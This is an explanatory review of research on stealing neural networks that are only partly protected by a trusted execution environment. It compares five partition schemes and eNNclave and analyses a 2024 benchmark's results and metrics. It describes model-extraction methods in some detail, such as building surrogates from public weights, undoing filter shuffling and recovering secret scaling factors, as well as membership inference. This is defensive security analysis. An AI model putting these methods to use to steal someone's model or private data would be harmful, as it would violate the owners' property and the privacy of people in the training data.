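# Stealing Neural Networks That Are Only Partly Protected by a Trusted Execution Environment: The Experiments and the Defences

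## What the enclave hides, what the attacker sees, and how theft is measured

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer where the hardware prevents the machine's owner and operating system from reading the code and data. Companies can use enclaves to protect neural networks that they have trained and installed on customers' devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on the security of such deployments, explains that running a network on the device keeps the user's data local, shortens the wait for an answer and saves bandwidth. Running it there also puts the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, on hardware that belongs to somebody else. About a quarter of the attack papers in the review and about half of the defences concern the theft of intellectual property.

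Encrypting the model file only delays theft, because the device has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences on mobile devices, describes tools that copy the model out of memory once it is decrypted. An enclave prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights only in memory that the device's owner cannot read.

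### Enclaves and their cost

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the main commercial designs differ in what they isolate. Intel SGX turns part of a single program's memory into an enclave, AMD SEV isolates a whole virtual machine, and ARM TrustZone, which many phones have, runs a separate system alongside the normal one. A model's owner can also use remote attestation to verify from a distance that the secret part has arrived inside the enclave.

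Running the entire network inside the enclave is slow, because an enclave of this kind computes on the main processor and neural networks depend on graphics processors (GPUs). *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark on which much of the later work builds, cites a slowdown of up to 50 times from the paper on Slalom, an earlier system for sharing a network's work between an enclave and a GPU. Its own measurements, on a desktop with SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080, show a similar slowdown. Three standard image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) processed 6.56, 7.67 and 1.55 images per second with the whole model in the enclave, and 495, 289 and 103 on the unprotected GPU, which makes the enclave about 37 to 76 times slower. None of the three came near the 30 images per second that the paper uses as the minimum for a real-time service.

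A GPU with its own enclave would remove the difficulty, and such GPUs exist. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 card for data centres, has a confidential computing mode. As of 2024, the RTX 4090 and the RTX A6000, which ordinary users and small firms might own, did not. Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090. Those prices suggest that the obstacle for consumers was largely commercial, since the feature came only with expensive data-centre hardware.

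Huang and colleagues describe a later research prototype for phones, TZ-LLM, which runs a complete language model inside TrustZone and gives the enclave a small driver for the phone's neural accelerator. Compared with unprotected execution, it adds 5.2 to 28.3% to the time before the first word of output and 1.3 to 4.9% to the time taken to generate the rest. These percentages are hard to compare with the 50-fold figure, which comes from enclaves without an accelerator, but they suggest that such a large slowdown is not inevitable. If designs like this reached ordinary phones, there would be much less reason to split models, but they have not yet done so. An enclave that serves many different models needs support from file formats, software frameworks and accelerator interfaces together, and Huang and colleagues find that mobile platforms still lack a widely adopted system that provides it.

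### The bargain behind a shielded partition

Most of this literature studies a compromise called a shielded partition, in which the enclave runs a small part of the network and the GPU runs the rest from ordinary memory. The idea comes from conventional software, where a program can keep its cryptographic keys in an enclave and leave the remaining code outside. The analogy is imperfect because a programmer knows which bytes are the key, whereas training a network end to end on private data may change every weight, and it is far from clear which weights hold the secret.

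The designers of these schemes also promise less than secrecy. They aim to reduce a white-box attacker, who can read the weights, to a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. More exactly, the attacker should receive only the predicted label, such as "cat", with no indication of how confident the model was. According to Zhang and colleagues, white-box theft usually takes a negligible number of queries and yields an accurate copy, while black-box theft usually takes tens of thousands and yields a poor one. Nobody in this line of work claims to stop an attacker from learning something through the labels. Putting the whole model in the enclave would not stop that either, so the fully shielded model serves as the upper limit of what a partition can achieve.

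### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the benchmark is, in effect, the person holding the device. That person may install malicious software or control the operating system, and can read whatever is in the GPU's memory. Huang and colleagues regard this as one of the more practical positions for an attacker, since it requires no access to anyone else's phone. Li and colleagues assume that the enclave itself is secure. They exclude physical tampering, such as manipulating the supply voltage, and side channels, which leak information through timing, power draw and the like.

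The attacker also knows the architecture of the victim model (the private network under attack) or can work out an equivalent one. This assumption is reasonable in practice because the exposed layers reveal much of the structure and developers mostly build on a few well-known designs.

The attacker may also use public pre-trained networks and public data sets, which are free to download. These help the attacker more than anything else in the threat model, but researchers on model theft had tended to neglect them. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that many omit whether the thief's copy began from a pre-trained model, even though this affects how strong the attack is.

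Finally, the attacker may ask the victim model to label some inputs, but fewer than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training set. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 queries. That is a very small budget for this field, where the lowest bracket that Oliynyk and colleagues use covers everything below 10,000. The limit is harder to justify here than for an online service that counts and charges for requests, because the attacker holds the model and can query it freely. The better justification is that the attacker may have little suitable data to query it with, and Zhang and colleagues do describe their attacker as having a small amount of data.

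The assumption that the attacker sees only labels can be partly checked against real apps. Zhang and colleagues took eight common on-device tasks, among them text recognition, speech recognition and face recognition, and picked the three most downloaded Android apps for each from three app markets. All 24 returned a prediction without confidence scores, though some apps appear under several tasks, so the list contains only 20 distinct names. The survey also covers only what apps display to their users, and an attacker who controls the device can inspect data that the apps don't display. The label-only assumption therefore holds only if the confidence scores never leave the enclave.

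A determined attacker can also observe the intermediate results that pass between the GPU and the enclave. Li and colleagues point out that if these are unencrypted, an attacker can collect the inputs and outputs of a shielded convolution layer and recover its weights by solving linear equations. The benchmark's theft experiments use only exposed weights, public models and labels, so a defence that scores well in them is not guaranteed to stop an attacker who intercepts this traffic.

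### How the theft works

The basic method for stealing a model is older than shielded partitions and needs no access to weights. The attacker collects inputs, has the victim model label them, and trains their own network, called the surrogate model, on the resulting pairs until it imitates the victim. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published a well-known version, Knockoff Nets, in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues use its code.

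Against a shielded partition, the attacker can improve on this by preparing the surrogate before training it. In the benchmark, the attacker first infers the victim's architecture from the exposed part and the outputs, then picks a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, and finally replaces the public weights with the victim's wherever the GPU exposes them. The public weights remain in the positions that the enclave hides, and training on the few hundred labelled queries then only has to correct the mismatch between the two sets of weights.

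The amount of repair needed depends on how the victim was trained. Developers seldom train a network from random weights. They usually fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on private data. The victims in the benchmark were made this way. Many of the patterns a public image model detects are also useful for the new task, so fine-tuning need not change the corresponding weights much.

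The benchmark provides indirect evidence for this. ShadowNet, one of the schemes tested, adds noise to a layer's filters (the blocks of weights that each detect one pattern) and shuffles their order before sending them to the GPU. Zhang and colleagues removed the noise, compared each filter with every filter in the same layer of the public model, and assigned it the position of the nearest one. This put more than 95% of the filters back in their correct positions. Nearly every filter must therefore have stayed closer to its own starting point than to any other filter in the layer, even after 100 passes through the private training data. The test shows only this relative closeness, not how far the weights moved in absolute terms. For language models, Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that exploits the same resemblance by comparing the directions of disguised weights with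 those of public ones.

An attacker who downloads the right public model already has an approximate version of the layers in the enclave, so a few hundred queries can be enough to recover much of what the enclave hides.

### Baselines and metrics

The benchmark compares each attack with two baselines. In the no-shield baseline, every weight is exposed, so the attacker can use the victim itself as the surrogate. In the black-box baseline, the enclave holds the whole model and the attacker sees only the labels it returns. The attacker still knows which public model the victim came from and starts the surrogate from it. The black-box result therefore already includes the benefit of public knowledge, and anything an attack achieves beyond it comes from the exposed weights.

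Most of the results in this literature are accuracies. Write s(x) for the surrogate's label on input x, v(x) for the victim's label and y for the correct one, and take N test inputs. Then

accuracy = (number of inputs with s(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs with s(x) = v(x)) / N

Accuracy measures whether the stolen model is useful, while fidelity measures how closely it reproduces the victim, errors included. The two scores can differ widely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the no-shield surrogate reached only 56.60% accuracy but 96.69% fidelity, because the victim is right little more than half the time and the surrogate copies its mistakes. An exact copy should score 100% on fidelity, but the no-shield scores across the benchmark range from 93.43% to 99.95%, so even this ceiling contains some noise.

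A third measure is how well the surrogate helps an attacker fool the victim with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that make a model misclassify them. Such examples are easiest to construct with a model's weights, so an attacker can build them on the surrogate and try them on the victim. The share that succeeds is the transfer rate, which the benchmark reports as attack success rate. For the two baselines, it is at least 98.77% without a shield and between 4.15% and 27.46% in the black-box setting. Transfer rates are hard to compare across papers because the limits on the size of the alteration vary, and larger alterations fool a model more easily whatever the quality of the theft. Oliynyk and colleagues found twelve papers that report transfer, with limits from 0.01 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use 0.03.

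In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a given example, such as a particular person's photograph, was in the victim's private training set. The attack exploits the fact that networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Since the victim gives out no confidence scores, the attacker takes them from the surrogate and trains a second, small classifier to label each example "member" or "non-member" based on those scores. The benchmark uses equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The black-box baseline also scores 50%, because its surrogate starts from a public model that was never trained on the private data. Without a shield, the attack is right 58.73% to 82.75% of the time on the three main architectures. The 50% baseline result comes from one attack with a small query budget, so it does not prove that labels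 reveal nothing about membership.

### Two ways to express the damage

To compare schemes across models and data sets, Zhang and colleagues divide each result by its black-box counterpart:

relative accuracy = attack accuracy / black-box accuracy

A value of 1.00 means that the exposed part did not help the attacker. The value for an entirely unprotected model varies from 1.85 to 6.66 across the twelve main combinations of model and data set, with an average of 4.28. The low values all come from UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the benchmark sorts into four classes. With so few classes, even the black-box surrogate is right almost half the time, which limits how large the ratio can be. For membership inference, the ratio cannot exceed 2.00 because the baseline accuracy is 50%, so the average of 1.39 for unprotected models is more serious than a comparison with 4.28 suggests.

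The same accuracies yield a second measure that fixes both ends of the scale:

share of the gap recovered = (attack − black-box) / (no-shield − black-box)

A share of 0 means black-box protection and 1 means no protection, so 1 minus the share is the fraction of the gap that a defence has closed. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a defence. The table gives two benchmark results for AlexNet under a scheme that shields only the last layer. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the others using the formulas above.

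| Data set | Black-box accuracy | Attack accuracy | No-shield accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.38% | 77.15% | 83.72% | 3.16 | 89% |
| UTKFace | 48.62% | 88.74% | 90.01% | 1.83 | 97% |

The scheme protects the face classifier much better than the photograph classifier when measured by relative accuracy, but slightly worse when measured by the gap. The attacker recovered all but 3% of what full exposure of the face classifier would have given. The gap seems the fairer measure for a defence whose stated aim is to come close to the black-box level.

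The share becomes erratic when the two baselines are close together. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because every accuracy comes from a separate training run. For instance, the attack reached 93.10% against one partly shielded ResNet34, while the no-shield baseline for the same model was 91.05%. This isn't good evidence that the shield helped the attacker, because a difference of two percentage points in these tables is probably too small to support a conclusion.

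## Five published ways of choosing what to shield

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems from 2018 to 2023 that split a network between an enclave and a GPU. They excluded five that did not fit their threat model and sorted the other ten into five categories by what the enclave holds. Depending on the category, the enclave holds the deep layers, which are nearest the output (represented in the benchmark by DarkneTZ); the shallow layers, which are nearest the input (Serdab); the weights with the largest absolute values (Magnitude); a selection of intermediate layers (SOTER); or the non-linear layers, with everything else disguised (ShadowNet).

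Of the ten systems in the longer review that Li and colleagues published a year later, five were designed to protect the model, four to protect the user's input from a cloud server, and one, AegisDNN, to protect the output from tampering. Among the five benchmarked schemes, only Serdab was not designed to keep the weights secret.

### One network, five splits

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the categories with a four-layer network: Conv1, ReLU1, Conv2 and ReLU2. A convolution layer (Conv) passes learned filters over its input and computes weighted sums. A ReLU layer replaces every negative number with zero and has no weights. The table's last column gives the setting that the benchmark used on full-sized networks.

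| Scheme | In the enclave | On the GPU | Shielded in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Conv2, ReLU2 | Conv1, ReLU1 | The last classification layer |
| Serdab | Conv1, ReLU1 | Conv2, ReLU2 | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest weights of Conv1 and Conv2, and both ReLUs | The remaining weights of Conv1 and Conv2 | The largest 1% of weights |
| SOTER | ReLU1, Conv2 (a random choice) | Conv1, ReLU2, with weights multiplied by a secret number | A random 20% of layers |
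| ShadowNet | ReLU1, ReLU2 | Conv1, Conv2, both disguised | All ReLU layers |

Some schemes look more protective on the small network than they are. DarkneTZ hides half of that network, but only one layer of a real classifier in the benchmark. ShadowNet hides two of the four layers, but both are ReLUs, which have no weights. The convolution weights all stay outside the trusted environment, so their secrecy depends on the disguise.

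DarkneTZ and Serdab cut the network at a single point, as did most systems before 2021. The other three cut it in several places, so intermediate results pass back and forth between the enclave and the GPU, where an attacker can collect them. Magnitude and ShadowNet therefore add a one-time pad, a random mask that the enclave uses only once, to the data before sending them to the GPU. This works for linear layers such as convolutions, because the enclave can subtract the mask's effect from the result, but it does not work for a ReLU. Li and colleagues explain that designers usually keep the non-linear layers in the enclave for this reason, and that doing so adds little work because these layers account for less than 5% of the computation.

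### Shielding one end of the network

In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) proposed running the last layers in the enclave when the device's owner is untrusted, to prevent membership inference. According to Li and colleagues, experiments showed that this attack worked only with the outputs and gradients of the last layers (a gradient shows how a change in each weight would alter the model's error). Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues reasoned that if the enclave hid those layers, an attacker could not use the others to infer membership.

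For DarkneTZ, Li and colleagues list white-box membership inference as the attack and no test of model stealing. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker in the original tests did not start from a pre-trained model or public data. Even if the early layers reveal nothing about who was in the training set, they may still be valuable to a thief who wants working filters. The evidence for DarkneTZ did not address that possibility.

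Serdab (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) puts the opposite end of the network, the first few layers, in the enclave so that a cloud server can process a user's data without seeing it. After these layers, the intermediate results no longer resemble the input, so Serdab's designers considered it safe to show them to the server. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) also describes Serdab as protecting users' data, not the model's secrecy. The later layers are "harmless" in the sense that they do not reveal the user's picture, but this does not imply that their weights are useless to someone copying the model. The benchmark's results for Serdab are evidence against shielding shallow layers to prevent theft, but they do not refute its designers' claims.

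### Shielding the largest weights

In 2022, Hou, Liu and colleagues published the scheme that the benchmark calls Magnitude. It keeps the weights with the largest absolute values from every convolution layer in the enclave, and the recommended share is 1%. Like DarkneTZ's designers, they assumed that the device's owner is the attacker. They had observed that adding noise to a few of a network's weights makes its accuracy collapse. They argued that large weights matter most to the output, so a copy without them should be close to worthless.

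Li and colleagues tested this method against model stealing by retraining, in which the attacker takes the exposed weights and retrains the network to fill in what is missing. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, this attacker also lacked a surrogate built from a pre-trained model.

That omission matters because a weight can be essential and still be easy to replace. Removing 1% of the weights may ruin the network, but an attacker can replace every missing weight with its counterpart from the public model, and this will work well if fine-tuning changed the large weights only slightly. The security claim depends on how hard those weights are to guess, but the noise experiment shows only how much the network relies on them.

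### Disguising the layers on the GPU

SOTER is intended for models that a company installs on other people's devices, where the attacker might be a business competitor. Shen and colleagues wanted the GPU to do most of the work without seeing any weight in its original form. They used a property of many operators, as they call the individual steps of a network. If F is a convolution, X its input and μ a positive number, then

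F(μX) = μF(X)

Multiplying a convolutional layer's filter weights by μ multiplies its output by μ. The enclave can therefore multiply the weights by a secret μ, send the layer to the GPU, and divide the result by μ when it comes back. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, also scale this way, as do ReLU and the usual pooling steps, which shrink an image by summarising small patches. This could make the model much faster, since convolutions make up 93.5% of the computation in VGG19, a standard image classifier.

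By default, each operator with this property has an 80% chance of going to the GPU. The first two operators always stay in the enclave, so SOTER would never produce the split in the table, where Conv1 is exposed. The enclave also checks the exposed layers for tampering by sending the GPU test inputs with known answers. Shen and colleagues kept the first two operators in the enclave because an attacker who knew the genuine inputs to the exposed layers could spot the test inputs more easily.

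Scaling only the exposed layers would reveal the secret scaling factors. Suppose the GPU runs a scaled convolution and returns μ₁z, where z is the true result. The enclave recovers z, applies a ReLU and sends the output back to the GPU. The ReLU leaves positive values of z unchanged, so the attacker sees both μ₁z and z for those values and can divide them to get μ₁. Shen and colleagues therefore scale the outputs of the enclave's operators by secret numbers too. The attacker then sees μ₁z and μ₂z, and dividing them gives only the ratio μ₁/μ₂.

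They claim that the scheme is semantically secure, meaning that an attacker with limited computing power cannot learn anything significant about the original weights from what the GPU holds. This is hard to accept because one number scales a whole layer, which leaves the ratio between any two weights in that layer unchanged. An attacker who has the public version of the layer could estimate the scaling factor by comparing that version with the scaled weights. Li and colleagues also warn that such a disguise may be cracked.

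Shen and colleagues also ran a stealing experiment on VGG19 and on a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The attacker queried the victim with synthetic data amounting to 10% of the number of training samples and trained a substitute on the answers. For VGG19, the substitute was the smaller VGG13. They repeated the attack with different shares of the network on the GPU and compared SOTER with three other systems. The attacker's copy was least accurate when the whole model was shielded. AegisDNN leaves some layers on the GPU in their original form, and the copy improved sharply as more layers were exposed. SOTER did about as well as eNNclave, a system whose exposed weights are all public, and Shen and colleagues concluded that SOTER's protection was comparable to full shielding.

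The test gave this attacker plenty of labels, with a query budget at least ten times what the benchmark would later allow. But the substitute began with random numbers in place of all unknown weights, and the attacker did not get the free public model that a real thief would download first.

ShadowNet, by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2023), relies even more heavily on disguise. Its enclave keeps the non-linear layers, and the GPU receives all the convolution layers after a secret transformation that adds noise and shuffles the filters. The designers considered the exposed weights harmless because an attacker who does not know the transformation should be unable to reuse them. Like Magnitude, the scheme treats the device's owner as the attacker. According to Li and colleagues, the original evaluation used black-box model stealing as the attack. This attack does not use the disguised weights, so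 the evaluation could not show whether they would help an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues found that no earlier work on shielded partitions had systematically tested their security against an attacker with public models and data. The designers of all five schemes may have had good reasons to test as they did, particularly where theft was not their main concern.

### Systems outside the benchmark

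Zhang and colleagues excluded Slalom, DarKnight and GINN because these systems cannot prevent model stealing. All three are for cloud servers. Slalom hides the user's input from the GPU with one-time pads, and DarKnight hides it by mixing several inputs together with random noise. GINN checks that an untrusted server has computed correctly and does not try to keep anything private. None of the three protects the model itself, and hiding the inputs does not hinder a thief who owns the device and supplies them. Serdab has much the same purpose as Slalom but keeps some layers' weights in the enclave, which is presumably why it stayed in the benchmark.

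Goten protects inputs by splitting them into random-looking shares that reveal nothing on their own. It requires two enclaves that can verify each other, a stronger assumption than the benchmark's about a customer's device.

The remaining exclusion, eNNclave, is harder to justify. It was built to protect a model on an untrusted device, and Zhang and colleagues left it out because it made the protected models too inaccurate.

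### Exposing only public weights

In *eNNclave*, Schlögl and Böhme (2020) started with the same public networks that make the other schemes vulnerable. They cited research suggesting that when a developer retrains a network for a new task, the early layers change little while the last layers change drastically. They therefore treated the early layers as a general feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of useful patterns, and the last layers as a classifier, which uses those patterns to make a decision.

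The developer downloads a public feature extractor, freezes its weights, and trains only the classifier on the private data. The classifier runs inside the enclave and the extractor outside it. Since the private data never changed the extractor, its weights cannot contain any information about that data, and an attacker could have downloaded them anyway.

On the four-layer network, eNNclave could shield the same layers as DarkneTZ, Conv2 and ReLU2, but Conv1 would get its weights differently. Under DarkneTZ, the developer trains the whole network on private data and then decides where to split it, so Conv1 may carry traces of that training. Under eNNclave, the developer chooses the split first and leaves Conv1's weights unchanged. In TEESlice, the later defence by Zhang and colleagues, the developer also chooses the split before training on private data.

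In eNNclave, Schlögl and Böhme consider an attacker who owns the device, controls everything outside the enclave and knows all the public weights, which is close to the attacker in the benchmark. The review by Li and colleagues names an untrusted server as the opponent, but the original paper is mainly about a malicious client. The data enter the enclave once and only the label comes out, so the attacker cannot observe what passes between the shielded layers.

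Freezing the extractor lowers accuracy because it can no longer adapt to the new task. Schlögl and Böhme measured the loss by training each model twice, once with the extractor free to change and once with it frozen. On photographs of indoor scenes, freezing reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 59.7% to 57.1% when the extractor had been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of images, and from 62.9% to 60.1% when it had been trained on images of places. The accuracy of a small text model that predicts star ratings from reviews fell from 48.5% to 47.0%. The scheme was also slow, taking 1.3 seconds to process one image, 17 times as long as without protection. More than half of that time was spent starting the enclave, which could be done once for several images.

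Those losses of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points are much smaller than the average drop of 34% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The size of the private part may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas the VGG-16 classifier in the original tests had three trainable layers and about 5 million weights. The data sets also differed. Shen and colleagues ran the original software on VGG19 and found a drop of roughly 1% to 5.5%.

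The 34% figure also doesn't fit well with the rest of the benchmark paper. Zhang and colleagues call it about ten times the loss under TEESlice, but they put TEESlice's average relative loss at 0.34%. Ten times that is 3.4%, which would agree well with the other two measurements, so either the multiple or the percentage may be a mistake. Either way, the 34% is weak evidence that eNNclave's approach is impractical, because it applies at most to a version with a single private layer.

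Schlögl and Böhme tested speed and accuracy but did not try to steal a model. They based their case for security on the sound argument that frozen public weights hold no secrets. They also considered retraining some of the exposed layers to recover accuracy, which would sacrifice some secrecy. They could not precisely measure how much those layers would leak, and suggested repeating the known black-box attacks with an attacker who already has part of the model.

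## The 2024 benchmark: stealing models from their exposed layers

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of test that Schlögl and Böhme had suggested. They tested DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet, and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. In most tests, the attacker got a copy nearly as accurate as a completely unprotected model.

### From exposed weights to a working copy

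Suppose that a company has fine-tuned ResNet18 on private photographs and protects it with DarkneTZ, so that only the last layer runs in the enclave. The attacker recognises the architecture, downloads a public ResNet18 and overwrites its weights with the victim's in every layer except the last. If V is a weight in the victim, P is the public weight in the same position, and m is 1 for an exposed weight and 0 for a hidden one, the surrogate starts with

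starting weight = mV + (1 − m)P

For DarkneTZ, Serdab and SOTER, m has one value per layer. For Magnitude, it varies within a layer because the enclave holds only the largest 1% of the weights. ShadowNet exposes every convolution weight in disguise, so the attacker must first undo the disguise using the public model. This preparation is the only part of the attack that Zhang and colleagues did not automate. They do not explain how the attacker removes SOTER's secret multipliers, although their released code has a separate folder for attacking SOTER.

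Next, the attacker sends the victim a small set of images x₁, …, xₙ and records the labels v(x₁), …, v(xₙ). Training then changes the surrogate's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(v(xᵢ) | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the victim's label. The loss is small when the surrogate confidently gives the same answers as the victim. In the DarkneTZ example, this training mainly has to produce a last layer that turns the patterns found by the victim's own layers into the right labels.

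### Models, data and training

The benchmark covers five image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, and versions of VGG16 and VGG19 with batch normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. Pairing each classifier with four data sets makes 20 combinations. The published paper gives results for the 12 that involve AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG16, and the preprint has the other eight in an appendix.

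CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has 10,000 test images. All the pictures are 32 pixels wide. UTKFace has about 19,800 training images and 2,200 test images, and its four classes are racial categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian). STL10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The preprint lists 13,000 training images per class for STL10 but also describes it as much smaller than CIFAR-10, so 13,000 is probably the total across all classes.

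Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every victim for 100 passes through the private data, in batches of 64 images. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped after 60 passes. In the 12 main combinations, the victims' accuracy ranged from 56.46% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 to 95.47% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

The limit is fewer than 500 queries for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fewer than 198 for UTKFace. For CIFAR-100, that allows fewer than five labelled images per class.

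### How much the attacker recovered

ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is a typical case. An attacker with the whole victim reached 81.63% accuracy, and one with only labels and a public model reached 15.41%. Against DarkneTZ, the attack reached 70.11%. The two measures of damage are therefore

relative accuracy = 70.11 / 15.41 = 4.55

share of the gap recovered = (70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22 = 0.83

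DarkneTZ closed only 17% of the gap between no protection and full shielding.

The next table gives averages for all five schemes. The relative accuracies for 12 combinations come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for all 20 come from the extended journal version by Li and colleagues. The shares are averages calculated from the accuracies printed in the two papers.

| Scheme | Relative accuracy, 12 combinations | Relative accuracy, 20 combinations | Share of the gap recovered, 12 combinations | Share of the gap recovered, 20 combinations |
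|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 4.27 | 90% | 92% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 4.10 | 90% | 88% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 3.85 | 85% | 78% |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 4.20 | 79% | 87% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 4.56 | 89% | 93% |
| No shield | 4.28 | 4.57 | 100% | 100% |

In 85 of the 100 attacks (five schemes on 20 combinations each), the attacker recovered at least 80% of the gap. Even if an owner had known which scheme would leak least for each of the 12 main combinations, and had chosen it, the attacker would still have recovered 70% of the gap on average.

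The results fit how the attack works. For all five architectures, DarkneTZ was most protective on CIFAR-100, where the attacker recovered between 67% and 89% of the gap. There the attacker has to learn a missing last layer that separates 100 classes, with very few labels. Apart from one odd result for ResNet34, Serdab was most protective on AlexNet, where the attacker recovered 66% to 88% of the gap. The four layers Serdab hides make up a large part of that short network. Hiding four layers made little difference on the much deeper VGG networks, where the attacker recovered 93% to 99%.

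The ranking of the schemes is less certain than the overall result. SOTER ranks first over 12 combinations but third over 20, where Magnitude leads. The attacks did not change between the two papers. Li and colleagues report the same accuracies for the original 12 combinations and add the eight from the preprint's appendix. Over all 20, the schemes' averages range from 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 for no shield.

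ShadowNet's average also appears to be wrong. The 12 accuracies printed for ShadowNet give an average ratio of 3.98, not the published 4.28. Two low results for AlexNet account for most of the difference, so the printed average may come from an earlier set of runs. The journal version seems to have carried the error over, since its 20 accuracies give 4.39, not 4.56. The published 4.28 equals the no-shield average, which would suggest that ShadowNet gave no protection. The recalculated average makes the evidence for that slightly weaker, though ShadowNet is still the weakest of the five over all 20 combinations.

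Other inconsistencies are minor. The preprint and the published paper both give the no-shield average as 4.24 in the introduction, 4.26 in the discussion of results and 4.28 in the table. Both introductions also give the five schemes' averages as 3.76 to 3.92, a range that excludes the two highest, Serdab's and ShadowNet's.

### Fidelity and membership inference

The stolen copies also reproduced the victims' mistakes. Averaged over the 20 combinations in the preprint, fidelity was 98% with no shield and 24% in the black-box setting. Against the five schemes it was 93% for ShadowNet, 88% for DarkneTZ, 85% for Serdab, 82% for SOTER and 77% for Magnitude. Adversarial examples transferred at even higher rates, and those built on copies of DarkneTZ models fooled the victims at least 95% of the time. The preprint has no usable transfer result for Serdab because its column for that result repeats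 the fidelity figures.

For membership inference, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate set of victims. They split each data set into four parts, using two to train and test the victim and giving the attacker the other two to train the classifier that guesses membership. Over the 12 main combinations, the classifier was right 58% of the time for SOTER, 62% for Magnitude, 64% for DarkneTZ, 67% for Serdab and 70% for ShadowNet, compared with 70% for no shield and 50% for random guessing. DarkneTZ's result matters most because it was designed to stop this attack, yet the attacker still recovered 71% of the gap between random guessing and no shield. However, the victims classified at least 99.96% of their training images correctly but only 48% to 93% of new ones, and a network that has memorised its training data like this reveals membership more readily than a carefully trained product might.

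### The seven attacks that mostly failed

In seven of the 100 attacks, the attacker recovered less than half of the gap.

| Scheme | Model and data set | Attack accuracy | Black-box accuracy | No-shield accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | ResNet34, UTKFace | 45.87% | 46.16% | 87.65% | −1% |
| Magnitude | ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 14.31% | 12.07% | 91.05% | 3% |
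| Serdab | ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 30.88% | 12.07% | 91.05% | 24% |
| SOTER | AlexNet, UTKFace | 58.86% | 48.62% | 90.01% | 25% |
| ShadowNet | AlexNet, STL10 | 35.98% | 15.26% | 76.55% | 34% |
| SOTER | AlexNet, STL10 | 37.60% | 15.26% | 76.55% | 36% |
| Magnitude | ResNet18, UTKFace | 64.99% | 45.41% | 90.78% | 43% |

If the CIFAR-10 result is taken at face value, Magnitude protected ResNet34 almost as well as full shielding would have. With the same architecture on CIFAR-100, Magnitude failed: the attack reached 74.68% and recovered 90% of the gap. An owner relying on Magnitude would have had no obvious way to predict which result they would get.

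ShadowNet's low result on STL10 probably reflects a failed attack rather than a successful defence. ShadowNet disguises AlexNet's weights the same way whatever the training data, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker's copy had a fidelity of 100%. In the membership experiment, AlexNet on STL10 leaked about as much under ShadowNet (65.57%) as with no shield (65.12%).

Chance may explain SOTER's two results, since SOTER randomly picks which layers to hide. AlexNet has so few layers that a fifth of them is only one or two, so the protection could depend heavily on which ones SOTER picks.

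Magnitude's two near-perfect scores on ResNet34 are harder to dismiss, because replacing the largest weights with public values may disrupt that network so badly that a few hundred labels cannot repair it. But a real attacker would not have to settle for a copy that is right 14% of the time. They could set aside some of their labelled images to test the copy, see that it was useless, and train again with a different learning rate or starting point, without making any more queries. The tables give one accuracy per attack and no spread over repeated runs, so they do not show whether a second attempt would have worked.

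### Is the black-box floor too low?

Relative accuracy is calculated by dividing by the black-box result, so any problem with that baseline affects every ratio. For a fully exposed VGG19, relative accuracy is 8.49 on CIFAR-10, where the black-box accuracy was 10.90%, and 1.95 on UTKFace, where it was 46.44%. In an average of ratios, the CIFAR-10 result counts more than four times as much as the UTKFace result.

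The relative accuracy also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Li and colleagues report 3.47 for DarkneTZ on ResNet34, which matches the average attack accuracy divided by the average black-box accuracy. Calculating the ratio for each data set and then averaging the four ratios, as their main table does, gives 4.38.

A more serious concern is that the black-box attacker may have trained its surrogates unusually badly. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, was 24.38% with AlexNet, 19.88% with ResNet18, 14.62% with VGG16, 12.07% with ResNet34 and 10.90% with VGG19. All five started from public image models and could have had almost 50 labelled examples per class, yet the last two did little better than guessing. The AlexNet surrogate was the most accurate, although its victim was the least accurate of the five.

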